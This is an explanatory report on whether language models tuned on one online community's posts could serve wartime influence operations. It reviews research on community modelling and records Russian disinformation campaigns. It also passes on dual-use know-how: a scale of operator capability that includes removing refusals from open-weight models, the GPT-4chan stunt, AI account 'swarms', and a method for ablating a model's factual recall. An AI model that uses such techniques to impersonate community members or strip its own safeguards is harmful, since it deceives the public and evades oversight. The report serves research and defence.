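# Community-tuned language models in wartime influence operations: the evidence from the Russia-Ukraine war

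## What a community-tuned model is and what the threat claim requires

A community-tuned model is a language model trained further on the posts of one online community, so that it responds to news and questions much as that community's members do. Social scientists built early examples to study public opinion. Such a model could also be used in an influence operation, an organised and usually deceptive attempt to shape what a target audience believes or does. It could be especially useful in wartime, when people form views of an event before anyone has established the facts. Russia's war against Ukraine, a full-scale invasion since February 2022, is the main source of evidence on whether this worry is justified.

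### Influence operations

Definitions of influence operations differ on whether the message must be false. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, uses a French government definition that requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, require only that the effort be covert or deceptive, so the message itself may be true. The wider definition fits community-tuned models better. A comment urging people to wait for proof before blaming anyone contains no false statement, but it deceives readers who take the account for a fellow member's.

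Goldstein and colleagues list other aims operators may have besides persuasion. Operators may want to activate people who already agree, or to distract people from an unwelcome story by surrounding it with alternatives, which can work even if no one changes their mind.

Much of the work in an influence operation is impersonation. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Investigators often recognise such accounts by small slips, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Identical text pasted across many accounts also gives them away. People who can imitate others well are scarce, and a language model might be able to do their work.

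### Prompts, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers over a huge body of text until the network predicts the next word well. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. It contains no information more recent than its training text. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a model trained before COVID-19, which produces plausible but invented answers to questions about the disease. Many current chatbots can search the web, but a search helps only after someone has reported the facts.

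The simplest way to make a model sound like a community is a persona prompt, which instructs the model to play a member of that community. This does not change the model's parameters, so the output draws on whatever the original training text contained about such people. A user can also paste real posts from the community into the prompt, which gives the model examples to imitate but still leaves the parameters unchanged. However, *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) cites evidence that demographic persona descriptions can lead to stereotyped behaviour, and gives this as a reason to train on social media data instead.

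Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A model fine-tuned on one community's posts is called community-tuned, and it tends to write like that community's members even when the prompt names no persona.

An adapter is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Full fine-tuning can adjust all 16.8 million of them. An adapter leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Training then adjusts only the roughly 65,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, or 0.4 per cent as many. The method is usually called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An adapter trained on a community's posts counts as community tuning because the running model has different parameters from the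 original.

### Where community modelling came from

Earlier research had compared how political communities use individual words. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on the communities' tweets. They sorted American Twitter users into Republicans and Democrats by the politicians each user followed, took about 4.7 million tweets from each side, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on each set. They then had both models complete sentences. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "hero" from the Democratic model and "liar" from the Republican one.

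The main test used 30 people and groups from a national election survey of April 2020. Each model generated a thousand completions about each of them, a separate program scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the average served as the community's stance. The party whose model had the higher average was predicted to be the warmer one, and this was checked against the answers of real Republicans and Democrats. The best tuned version was right 97 per cent of the time. A larger, untuned model from the GPT-3 family, prompted to speak as a Democrat or a Republican, reached 93 per cent at best. Prompting therefore came close to tuning even then, though on a coarse test with two possible answers.

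Jiang and colleagues also checked synthetic tweets for copying and found that between 65 and 70 per cent of those checked were already in the training data. Copying does little harm in a survey about Joe Biden, because both communities had long since formed their opinions of him. It would be a serious weakness just after an event that nobody had yet tweeted about.

Their purpose was to help partisans understand each other, and they warned that a model is no substitute for talking to people. They also advised drawing conclusions from statistical patterns, never from single synthetic tweets. An influence operation would instead have to rely on single posts, since those are what its readers see.

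Models like these continue a text but do not reliably answer a question. To get around this, He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, gave a larger model, GPT-4o, batches of posts from five political and three diet-related Reddit forums and had it write questions that would divide the forums, along with each forum's answer. For example, on taxing legal marijuana, the r/Liberal answer was to fund public services and the r/Anarcho_Capitalism answer was little or no tax. They fine-tuned a smaller model for each forum on these pairs and tested the models on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had also written, with human annotators checking the answer key. Full fine-tuning of the smaller open model took about three minutes on four processors, and training an adapter took about thirty seconds on one. These models learned from GPT-4o's digest of the posts rather than the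 posts themselves, so they are a borderline case under the definition.

Community-tuned models have legitimate uses. Surveys are slow and expensive, and people are less candid on sensitive subjects. He and colleagues included a forum on eating disorders partly because a model of it might help health officials notice dangerous advice early. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) lists opinion polls, focus groups, debates and behavioural experiments among the things researchers simulate with language models, often using only prompts.

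More recent work studies communities' reactions rather than their standing opinions. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected nearly 10,000 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles from 2020, as a benchmark for what a model writes about the same articles. They too described the community to the model in prompts and did no tuning.

Goldstein and colleagues describe an early community-tuned model called GPT-4chan, which a researcher made by fine-tuning a downloadable model on posts from the forum 4chan. The researcher put more than 30,000 of its messages on the same forum within three days, so the model was posting among the people it imitated. The project had nothing to do with social science, a state or a war. Several AI researchers condemned the stunt in an open letter.

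### The hours after an unclear event

An operator can prepare material on a war's long-running disputes weeks ahead, but not on an unexpected explosion in a residential district. For some hours after the explosion, outsiders may not know who fired, how many people died or whether the first video is genuine, but people post about it anyway.

Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, use the term epistemic stance for a community's habitual way of handling unclear evidence. Its members may dispute a report, propose another cause, suspend judgement, demand evidence or defer to an authority, and the community's stance is the share of its responses that falls into each category. Communities with the same opinion can have different stances. Two may hate the same army, but one will ask for footage while the other waits for the defence ministry. Military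 bloggers, who run Telegram channels that report and comment on the war from one side, reacted in sharply different ways to the Bucha killings and the Mariupol theatre bombing of 2022, depending on their side. Their platform also matters because, according to Gerard and colleagues, Telegram became a primary source of information on the war and serves about 39 per cent of Ukrainians and 19 per cent of Russians.

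To steer such a conversation early, an operator has to produce posts that fit the community's habits without a prepared script for the event. Normally that takes people who know the community's slang, grudges and trusted sources. Shortcuts risk detection. Goldstein and colleagues describe a Russian military intelligence front, the Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists plagiarised one another until an editor elsewhere noticed.

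They also give a simple condition for when a model saves money. Say a person can write *L<sub>h</sub>* posts an hour, or review *L<sub>r</sub>* machine-written ones, and a share *p* of the machine's output is usable. If generating text costs almost nothing, the machine is the cheaper option when

*L<sub>r</sub>* / *L<sub>h</sub>* > 1/*p*.

If one post in five is usable, reviewing is faster than writing as long as the reviewer can get through more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not demanding. But the reviewer must be able to tell which posts are usable, and in a close-knit community that again takes somebody who knows the community. A community-tuned model could raise *p*, the share of usable posts, but it would matter far more if it made the knowledgeable reviewer unnecessary. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa,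 predicts that effective operations will still depend on locally embedded networks, and that mixed human and machine campaigns are therefore more likely than fully autonomous ones.

### Five claims that must all hold

For community-tuned models to be a real threat in wartime, five claims have to be true together:

1. The model imitates the community on new events.
2. Its output passes as a member's.
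3. The output changes opinions or the appearance of consensus.
4. Operators use such models.
5. Defences miss them.

Goldstein and colleagues earlier listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience the text can influence. They made the list to find points at which to intervene. The five claims are for sorting evidence instead, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

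Imitating a community is different from passing as a member. Researchers can measure imitation in bulk by checking whether a few hundred outputs fall into the same proportions as the community's own posts. Each of those outputs might still read oddly to a regular, and a fluent post may pass even if hardly any member holds the view it expresses. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* lists names, profile images, regional references, religious symbols and political memories among the cues that mark someone as one of the group, and a model tuned on posts supplies at most some of these.

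The claim about effects covers two routes. A post may change what a reader thinks, which an experiment can test by comparing people who saw it with people who did not. Or many posts may change what a reader believes everyone else thinks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) emphasize the second route in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They argue that because people take cues from their peers, many seemingly independent accounts could influence a reader even if no single message persuades. They present this as a conditional projection, and a persuasion experiment with one reader and one text would not settle it.

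Use and detection are harder to separate. Investigators mostly learn about operations by catching them, so a lack of known cases could mean either that nobody used community-tuned models or that defences missed every one. Measuring how good a defence is requires tests in which the examiner knows the right answer. Platforms also look beyond wording for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. A well-imitated post does not by itself hide that connection.

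Each claim also requires comparing community tuning with the alternatives. If a persona prompt or a hired writer does the job equally well, community tuning adds little. That would offer little reassurance, because far more people can write a prompt than tune a model.

### Five levels of use

"AI propaganda" covers very different amounts of engineering. A five-step scale keeps them apart.

| Level | What the operator uses | Trained on the community's posts? |
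|---|---|---|
| 1 | A commercial chatbot, prompted for text | No |
| 2 | A self-hosted open-weight model with refusals removed | No |
| 3 | Personas that adapt to each conversation | No |
| 4 | A model trained on the target community's posts | Yes |
| 5 | A system that also retrains on the audience's reactions | Yes |

At level 1, the provider can log requests and close accounts. Level 2 uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter without its maker's supervision, so there are no provider logs to use as evidence. Removing the model's refusals, meaning its trained tendency to decline certain requests, may involve some fine-tuning, but not on the community's posts.

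Levels 1 to 3 are therefore not community tuning, even when the results are convincing. Level 3 is the most likely to be mistaken for it. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI-run accounts with lasting identities and memories that adjust to people's replies in real time. An operator could build such a swarm with prompts and stored notes, without changing the model's parameters. Testing many versions of a message and keeping the one that draws the most engagement is not community tuning either, because it selects a text without changing the model.

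Level 5 begins when the reactions are used to train the model further. Goldstein and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, using click-through data as an example, and noted that advertising firms have commercial reasons to develop the expertise.

The levels describe what an operator has built and need not come in order. A level 4 model might only draft posts for a person to copy out. Evidence for one level is not necessarily evidence for another. A chatbot company that bans a network for generating comments has documented level 1. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on bloggers' posts has shown that level 4 is technically possible, but not whether any operator has done it.

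## The record of information operations in the Russia-Ukraine war

Community tuning could give an influence operation two things, speed and inside knowledge of a community. The tactics that investigators have documented in this war differ widely in how much they depend on these, and some hardly depend on either.

### Who runs the operations

In *The Bear Necessities*, Google threat analysts Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) divide the pro-Russian side into six components. One, the government, sets the talking points and sponsors work in the other five, which range from state media to hacktivists (hackers who present themselves as volunteers for a cause). Contractors do some of the work. According to US sanctions announcements Sadowski and Wahlstrom cite, several Russian companies supported Doppelganger, a campaign known for copying newspaper websites, with sponsorship from Russia's presidential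 administration.

Many participants act without instructions, but they often take up a theme at the same time because they follow the same news and official statements. Sadowski and Wahlstrom point out that this can look like coordination, which is less common. A burst of similar posts an hour after an explosion is therefore weak evidence that anyone planned them, and even weaker evidence that a machine produced them.

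From 2022 these operators concentrated almost entirely on Ukraine. Sadowski and Wahlstrom now see them returning to older targets in Europe and the United States, having received quick feedback during the war on what works.

### Local channels and copied newspapers

A Telegram channel can look local with little more than a town's name and some neighbourhood news. In August 2026 anonymous channels with names such as "Typical Kryvyi Rih" and "Rivne Main" announced that the supermarket chain ATB was giving away monthly food baskets, children's sweets and 1,000-hryvnia vouchers for Independence Day. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, labelled the story clickbait. The example illustrates the format but doesn't establish that Russians were behind it.

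Political rumours spread the same way. In spring 2026 propagandists claimed that EU countries were about to forcibly return Ukrainians of military age. Monitors found similar messages in national Telegram channels and in regional channels and groups, and named ten regions where the claim was most common, according to results published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The investigative outlet Texty looked into a network of 2,000 fake TikTok accounts that pushed an anti-mobilisation hashtag in mid-2024, according to the news site Euromaidan Press.

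Running a local channel probably takes more everyday community knowledge than any other tactic in the record. Whoever runs it has to know which supermarket residents use, which officials they resent and how residents write, and has to use that knowledge daily. A community-tuned model could plausibly do much of this work. Speed matters less in these examples. Independence Day falls on the same date every year, so whoever wrote the supermarket posts could have prepared them well in advance.

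According to the Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake, Doppelganger's operators cloned the websites of *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* and published anti-Ukrainian articles on the copies under the names of Western journalists. When they lost a web address to exposure or a ban, they moved to another. To clone a newspaper's site, operators need its logo, layout and house style, all of which are public.

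Operators also use the branding of trusted news outlets to exploit current events. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed a popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in the summer of 2026, and street protests followed. Fornusek (2026) reports in *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* that within weeks a video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian was circulating. It discussed a nonexistent Reuters article about a supposed plot by Zelenskyy to assassinate Fedorov. Whoever made the video needed to know that Ukrainians trust Unian and were angry about Fedorov's dismissal, both of which were common knowledge among newspaper readers in Kyiv.

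### Storm-1516's staged witnesses

Storm-1516 is the operation with the best-documented reach. Researchers at Clemson University first identified it in December 2023, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025). Its operators invent an elaborate story about a contentious subject and support it with forged documents or a video of a supposed witness. They publish the story on a bogus news site, and anonymous accounts and pro-Kremlin influencers spread it on X.

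In 2025, Maitland and Lee traced 24 false claims about the war to Storm-1516 and 15 to Russia's state-funded outlets RT and Sputnik combined (*400 and Counting*, 2025). They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims.

In November 2025, a website posing as Britain's *Daily Express* reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had badly injured an airport worker while piloting a private plane and had promised money to keep it quiet. The story included a video of a man who called himself James Okafor and said he was the injured worker. A manager at the airport told Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, that no such accident had happened and that nobody of that name had ever worked there. The story had already drawn 7.8 million views across 1,410 posts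 in its first four days.

Huet and colleagues counted 34 such claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026, with 274 million views on X. Another 25 claims in 2025 attacked Ukraine directly. The choice of targets followed changes in who funded Ukraine. The United States was the subject of 11 claims in 2024, when it was Ukraine's largest funder, and of one in 2025, after American aid had almost stopped. Claims about France and Germany rose from 12 to 30 over the same two years.

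Other tallies for the same campaign are similar in size. Euromaidan Press's *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) reports that a single fabrication drew 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. It also describes a separate network of 280 websites that republishes such claims in dozens of languages.

The operators know their audiences. A French official who tracks these operations told Huet and colleagues that their makers were "people who know us very well, who read our press". In February 2026 the operators used a copy of FranceSoir, an anti-establishment French site, to publish invented emails linking President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The story drew 20.4 million views. For a claim that Macron has a low IQ, they copied a far-right site instead.

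Even so, this is knowledge of a country's public arguments, which newspapers report and commercial chatbots can partly describe. Tuning a model on one community's posts would be a roundabout way to get it. The timing didn't require fast work either. The Merz story appeared two days before the German parliament passed a budget with more aid for Ukraine, and the parliamentary calendar gives plenty of notice of such votes.

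*Disinformation update*, by the research team gnidaproject, notes that a real outlet can immediately deny a story published on a copy of its site and have the copy removed on copyright grounds. It suggests that this is why Storm-1516 went back to invented outlets for a time. If so, the change did not last, since the copies of the *Daily Express* and FranceSoir appeared after the impersonations began in July 2025.

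### Casualty figures from hackers

On 17 August 2025, posts began to spread on Telegram claiming to show the true losses of Ukraine's armed forces and crediting the information to a group of hacktivists. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) explains that the subject was a good choice because existing figures varied widely. Zelenskyy had reported 46,000 soldiers killed and 380,000 injured. *The Economist* had estimated between 60,000 and 100,000 deaths in 2024, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put Ukrainian losses as high as 400,000. These figures do not all count the same thing, and a reader who has seen several of them has little basis for rejecting another.

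Hacktivists can also present a figure as a leak from the enemy's own files, which a government spokesman cannot do. The self-described hacktivist group PalachPro tried something similar in February 2026, when it published screenshots from a Ukrainian government portal it said it had entered. According to Sadowski and Wahlstrom, the Ukrainian government had already explained that the portal did not hold that sort of data. They also cite reports that RT employees were in contact with another such group, RaHDit, and describe hacktivists repeating stories that state media had started. State media and hacktivists can therefore repeat each other's claims and appear to confirm them.

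Very little of this requires imitating how a community writes. The forger needs an official-looking document and a number for something the public doesn't know. The forger also doesn't need to hurry, because the total remains uncertain throughout the war.

### Invented soldiers and lawmakers

On 16 March 2022, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian news website. It lasted about a minute and appeared to show President Zelenskyy telling soldiers to lay down their arms. Michigan Public (2022) reported that viewers noticed the accent was wrong. The video soon came down.

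The tactic has since spread to lower-ranking officials. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-generated videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to a NewsGuard figure cited in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Detector Media describes another video, in which the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Stefanchuk, seemed to announce that only households with a man in the armed forces would get heating. Its maker exploited public sensitivity about both heating and mobilisation.

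Other fakes show much less familiarity with the people they imitate:

- A weeping conscript in a clip of November 2025 gives his age as 23, but the minimum age for conscription is 25, as DW's *Fact check* (2025) points out.
- AI-made "Polish soldiers" who attacked Ukraine in July 2026 wore altered uniforms and read mistranslated scripts, according to Polish experts in Kyiv Post's *Russian AI Deepfakes Posing as Polish Soldiers Rack Up 300,000 Views* (2026).
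- In a deepfake of the former official Rostyslav Shurma, Detector Media found Russian phrases scattered among the Ukrainian ones.

A model tuned on Ukrainian or Polish soldiers' posts might have corrected the scripts. It would not have corrected the uniforms or the accent.

These videos found an audience despite their mistakes. The Polish soldiers reached 300,000 views. Euromaidan Press counted more than 915,000 Facebook views after 7 May 2026 for another invented soldier, a Ukrainian who complained of two years without home leave. Korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* describes a wider campaign that mixed AI videos with paid authors and automated accounts. It gives 138.3 million views for the 29 channels and pages that platforms had blocked, out of 159 that analysts had reported. Many viewers either did not know enough to spot the errors or did not care. In both cases,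 the operator had less reason to invest in authenticity than the threat claim assumes.

### Towns that Russia had not taken

Analysts who map the front line rely on videos whose location they can confirm. Russian soldiers have exploited this since at least September 2025 by entering contested villages and raising a flag on camera, after which they left or died there. In 2026 some units stopped sending soldiers and instead filmed the village and used a video generator to add a soldier and a flag.

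The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, reports in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) that Russian sources posted at least 35 suspected AI flag videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026. Detection software rated only 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The case against the rest depends on flaws that trained analysts could see, such as a soldier several times too tall, a flag that melts into a roof, or shadows that do not match. ISW dates its first sighting to 11 June, although Kyiv Post had reported concern about AI flag videos some weeks earlier. Checking the location no longer exposes a fake, because the video usually shows the correct village.

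In three cases, footage appeared within two days of an official claim about territory. On 15 June Russia's defence ministry claimed the village of Dovha Balka, and suspected AI clips set there appeared the same day, RBC-Ukraine reported. On 3 July President Vladimir Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostiantynivka. At least four suspected clips appeared that day and the next. On 4 July Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Donald Trump, according to a Kremlin aide. On 12 August Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had liberated 26 settlements, and two days later a Russian source posted footage of Russian soldiers supposedly still in several of them.

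Same-day production in the first two cases is weak evidence of the speed that community tuning promises, because each event was Russia's own announcement and people on the Russian side could have known about it beforehand. Only the August footage was a response to something the other side had done, and it took two days.

ISW considers the clips a grassroots effort by several bloggers and some units, and names at least ten regiments and brigades that appear in them. The clips may have been meant partly for the Russian high command. The blogger Voin DV credited the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade with seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. A Ukrainian military observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors had investigated it for exaggerating its gains. After one especially crude video from Bilyi Kolodyaz, a Russian source claimed that the commander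 of the regiment involved had lost his post.

The ministry used the material anyway. *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 9 November that the ministry had reposted several clips, including one of a soldier waving a flag from a window in Dobropillya. In that clip, the edge of the flag attached to the pole suddenly switches to the opposite one. Ukrainian forces still held their lines in the city nearly three weeks after Putin had announced its fall. The practice has continued. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports a suspected fake of an artillery strike in Druzhkivka on 15 November.

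Several of the Russian military bloggers, who know the front best, openly mocked the units. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 7, 2026* (2026) summarises a post in which one blogger with ties to the Kremlin complained about false capture claims more generally. The blogger wrote that Ukrainian forces can easily disprove the claims and that Russian troops cannot call for strikes on a place their own side says it holds. A tuned language model would have been little help here, because the images gave the fakes away.

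### How the bloggers' language follows events

Military bloggers are also the most systematically studied community in this war. In *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline*, Gerard, Theisen and colleagues (2024) used 9.67 million Telegram posts from 989 channels. The posts date from October 2015 to August 2023, though few are older than late 2021. The researchers labelled a sample of channels by hand, then labelled the rest based on which channels cited or forwarded one another. This gave 325 pro-Russian and 243 pro-Ukrainian channels.

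They then measured "othering", the portrayal of a rival group as fundamentally different and dangerous. It includes claims that the rivals threaten one's culture or survival, claims that they are evil, and comparisons with animals or zombies. Human annotators labelled a few hundred posts. GPT-4o's labels for the same posts closely matched theirs, and it then labelled 20,000 more for about 70 dollars. They trained a smaller open-weight model on those labels and used it to label the corpus. The smaller model's chance-corrected agreement with the human majority was between 0.72 and 0.84 across categories and sides, where 1 is perfect.

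Othering among Russian bloggers rose mainly after American announcements of military aid, when they presented Russia as the victim of Western aggression. Among Ukrainian bloggers, it rose after gains and losses on the battlefield. Gerard and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research, though that research has the same lead author. Russian bloggers also emphasized purity and threats to their culture, while Ukrainian bloggers wrote about protecting people from physical danger.

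Posts with othering language also drew more views than other posts, even after adjusting for each channel's usual audience. In the week after a major event, this advantage grew sharply for Ukrainian bloggers but stayed about the same for Russian ones. An operator seeking attention in a Ukrainian channel would therefore gain most from such language just after a major event.

A model can learn these regular patterns, but so can a person. The main one is that Russian bloggers react to Washington and Ukrainian bloggers to the front. A community-tuned model would have to capture much more than that to be worth the effort. The study treats the whole week after an event as one period, so it can't show what happens in the first hours. The researchers chose the events partly from their own knowledge of the war, and they leave open whether the events caused the shifts.

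### Ukraine and its allies

Evidence about deception on the Ukrainian side is much thinner. A few days after the Zelenskyy deepfake of March 2022, a video appeared in which Putin seemed to announce a surrender. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* and DW's *The deepfakes in the disinformation war* both established that its maker had altered the mouth in a real address of 21 February. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian activist, shared the video on Twitter, then said in a follow-up that it was fake and praised the workmanship. Making it required footage of Putin but no knowledge of any online community. Sternenko's use of it also falls short of an influence operation, because he quickly admitted the deception.

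The Russian military made a more serious accusation on 18 July 2026. The press service of its southern grouping said that Ukraine's armed forces had published an AI-made video of a flag-raising in Kostiantynivka, according to Lenta.ru's *ВСУ уличили в публикации созданных ИИ фейков о Константиновке* (2026), a Russian news report based on the state agency TASS. The claim comes from one combatant about the other, and Russian sources had also posted suspected fakes about the town two weeks earlier. It could still be true, but someone independent needs to examine the video.

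Such accusations can themselves be part of an operation. Before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, a forged video in NewsGuard's name accused Kyiv of using the same methods that Russian operations use, according to StopFake.

The imbalance is partly because NewsGuard, ISW, DFRLab and Google all set out to study Russian activity in the investigations described above, and ISW takes some of its evidence from Ukrainian officers. The absence of Ukrainian, American or European operations from their reports is almost no evidence of how many there are.

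### What the counts leave out

A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, not that the person read it, believed it or lived in the country it was about. Total views can also hide differences in how stories spread. The Macron emails had far more views overall than the Merz story, but only about 540 per post, compared with about 5,500 for the Merz story. A few large accounts may have spread the Merz story, while thousands of tiny ones spread the emails.

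War content can also draw large numbers of views without being part of an influence operation. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels with synthetic presenters, machine-written scripts and invented headlines, including one that announced the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. The network's makers exploited public interest in the war and collected about seven times as many views as the 34 Storm-1516 claims.

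Belief may be the wrong thing to measure. The political scientist Alyona Hurkivska told Fornusek that Russian propagandists care less about convincing people of any one claim than about eroding their trust in politicians and institutions. That would explain why they described the Fedorov protests both as staged by the West and as a sign that support for the war was collapsing. Her account is also very hard to test by counting views or false claims.

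The sample has another bias that is directly relevant to community tuning. Investigators found many of these fakes because of mistakes such as a wrong accent, a mistranslated script or a giant soldier, so an operation that made no such mistakes would be less likely to appear in the record. NewsGuard's database held more than 450 false narratives about the war by July 2026, according to *Russia-Ukraine Disinformation Tracking Center* by Roache, Tewa and colleagues. It lists false statements, so it leaves out deceptive posts that contain none.

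## The experiment on how models respond to events they know nothing about

Records of the war show what operators published, but not whether a model can react to fresh news as a particular community would, which is the first of the five claims behind the threat. Gerard, Chang and Volkova published the most direct test of this claim in November 2025. They chose two events from 2022 that Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers had reacted to in opposite ways, blocked language models from recalling the facts of each event, and asked the models to comment on a description of it. They reasoned that if the models still responded as the bloggers had, the models had learned a community's habits and were not just repeating remembered posts.

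### What the bloggers wrote

The posts come from the Telegram collection that Gerard and colleagues had used to study othering. Gerard, Chang and Volkova selected posts from 20 February to 28 May 2022, nearly 50,000 from Russian-aligned channels and about 47,000 from Ukrainian-aligned ones. Roughly 1,000 to 1,500 posts from each side dealt with each event.

One event was the discovery of civilians' bodies in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, after Russian forces withdrew around the start of April. The other was the Russian airstrike on 16 March on the Mariupol drama theatre, where hundreds of civilians were sheltering.

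Annotators read the posts and grouped them by how the writer handled evidence, blame and doubt, until they found no new patterns. This produced a separate list of frames for each side and each event. Two experts then labelled 250 posts per event, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.76 and 0.83. GPT-4 labelled all the posts about the two events by majority vote over five runs. Every post received one frame, even if it contained several.

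| Event | Russian bloggers | Ukrainian bloggers |
|---|---|---|
| Bucha | Staged or faked, 66.5%; official denial or lack of formal proof, 28.55%; other, 4.95% | Visible evidence, 43.1%; moral condemnation, 25.6%; need for Western support, 22.4%; the rest in small categories |
| Mariupol theatre | Ukrainian troops used civilians as shields, 28.4%; Ukraine's defenders are the real villains, 10.4%; the information war matters most, 9.3%; staged, 6.5%; Western puppet masters, 5.4%; other, 40.0% | Verifiable evidence, 58.4%; moral condemnation, 19.1%; heroic resistance, 6.2%; other, 14.0%; the rest in small categories |

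A fixed habit does not easily explain the Russian column. Two thirds of Russian bloggers' posts on Bucha called it staged, but only about one in fifteen of their posts on the Mariupol theatre, roughly two weeks earlier, made the same claim. A model that had learned the Mariupol mix perfectly and applied it to Bucha would have been badly wrong. To get Bucha right, it needed more specific information, either from the prompt or from memory.

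The frames are also narrower than an epistemic stance, which is meant to be a general way of handling evidence. "Ukrainian troops hid behind civilians" is an accusation, and a model can repeat one without having learned anything about how the people who make it weigh evidence.

The largest Ukrainian frame has a different problem, because it consists of pointing to observable facts, such as bodies in the road or satellite images. A model that can't recall the event can only match this frame by repeating details from the prompt or inventing them. An operator might be happy with invented evidence, but inventing it is not the same behaviour as describing a photograph, as a blogger would.

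### A stance as a probability distribution

Because a stance consists of shares of responses, Gerard, Chang and Volkova can write it as a set of probabilities,

*π<sub>c</sub>*(*r* | *u*),

which is the probability that a post from community *c* makes response *r* in a situation with uncertainty *u*. They estimate it by counting posts. For the Russian bloggers on Bucha, the three probabilities are 0.665, 0.2855 and 0.0495. Counting a model's answers in the same way gives a second distribution, and the test is how far apart the two are.

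Their measure of this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a distribution *P* is

*H*(*P*) = −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*,

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share in category *k*. It is 0 bits when every answer falls into one category and 1 bit when the answers split evenly between two. Now pool the bloggers' distribution *P* and the model's distribution *Q* in equal parts to get *M*. If *P* and *Q* are identical, pooling changes nothing. If they differ, the pool is more mixed than its parts are on average, and the divergence is the extra entropy:

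JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*(*M*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)].

A score of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no category in common.

### The versions of the model

The researchers prepared several versions of each model. They fine-tuned one on real posts that the community had written before the event, which makes it a community-tuned model in the full sense. They gave a second version only a one-sentence persona prompt. They tried using that sentence as a standing instruction and repeating it before every question, and the results were similar.

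The controls were an untuned model with no persona, a model aligned with the opposing community, and an "oracle" condition as a reference for how good a score could get.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, sorted the answers into frames. Because one language model was grading others, Gerard, Chang and Volkova had two experts independently label 600 of the answers. The classifier's F1 score against the experts, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, was between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. It performed about as well on real posts. This largely resolves the concern about circular grading, but the classifier still makes enough errors to obscure a difference of a few hundredths between two versions.

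### Switching off the facts

Gerard, Chang and Volkova needed to remove the models' knowledge of Bucha without impairing their ability to write, so they used a method from *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on 100 texts about Bucha with its activity on 100 texts about other wartime events, and used the difference as a signature for Bucha. They then found the heads whose output most resembled this signature and reduced that output almost to zero.

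Accuracy on about 150 fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3 to 1.3 per cent, while accuracy on unrelated facts was still 98.0 per cent. The researchers also tested the models indirectly, by describing the events in other words or asking trick questions. The models named the town in 87.6 per cent of cases before and 3.2 per cent afterwards when given the descriptions, and in 91.8 per cent before and 4.8 per cent afterwards when asked the trick questions.

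In these tests, the models could no longer produce the facts, but this doesn't show that the facts were gone. Su and colleagues change how strongly a few heads contribute, and anyone can reverse that change. They also mention earlier findings that a different part of the network, the multi-layer perceptrons, acts as its memory. The method may therefore have blocked a route to the facts without removing them.

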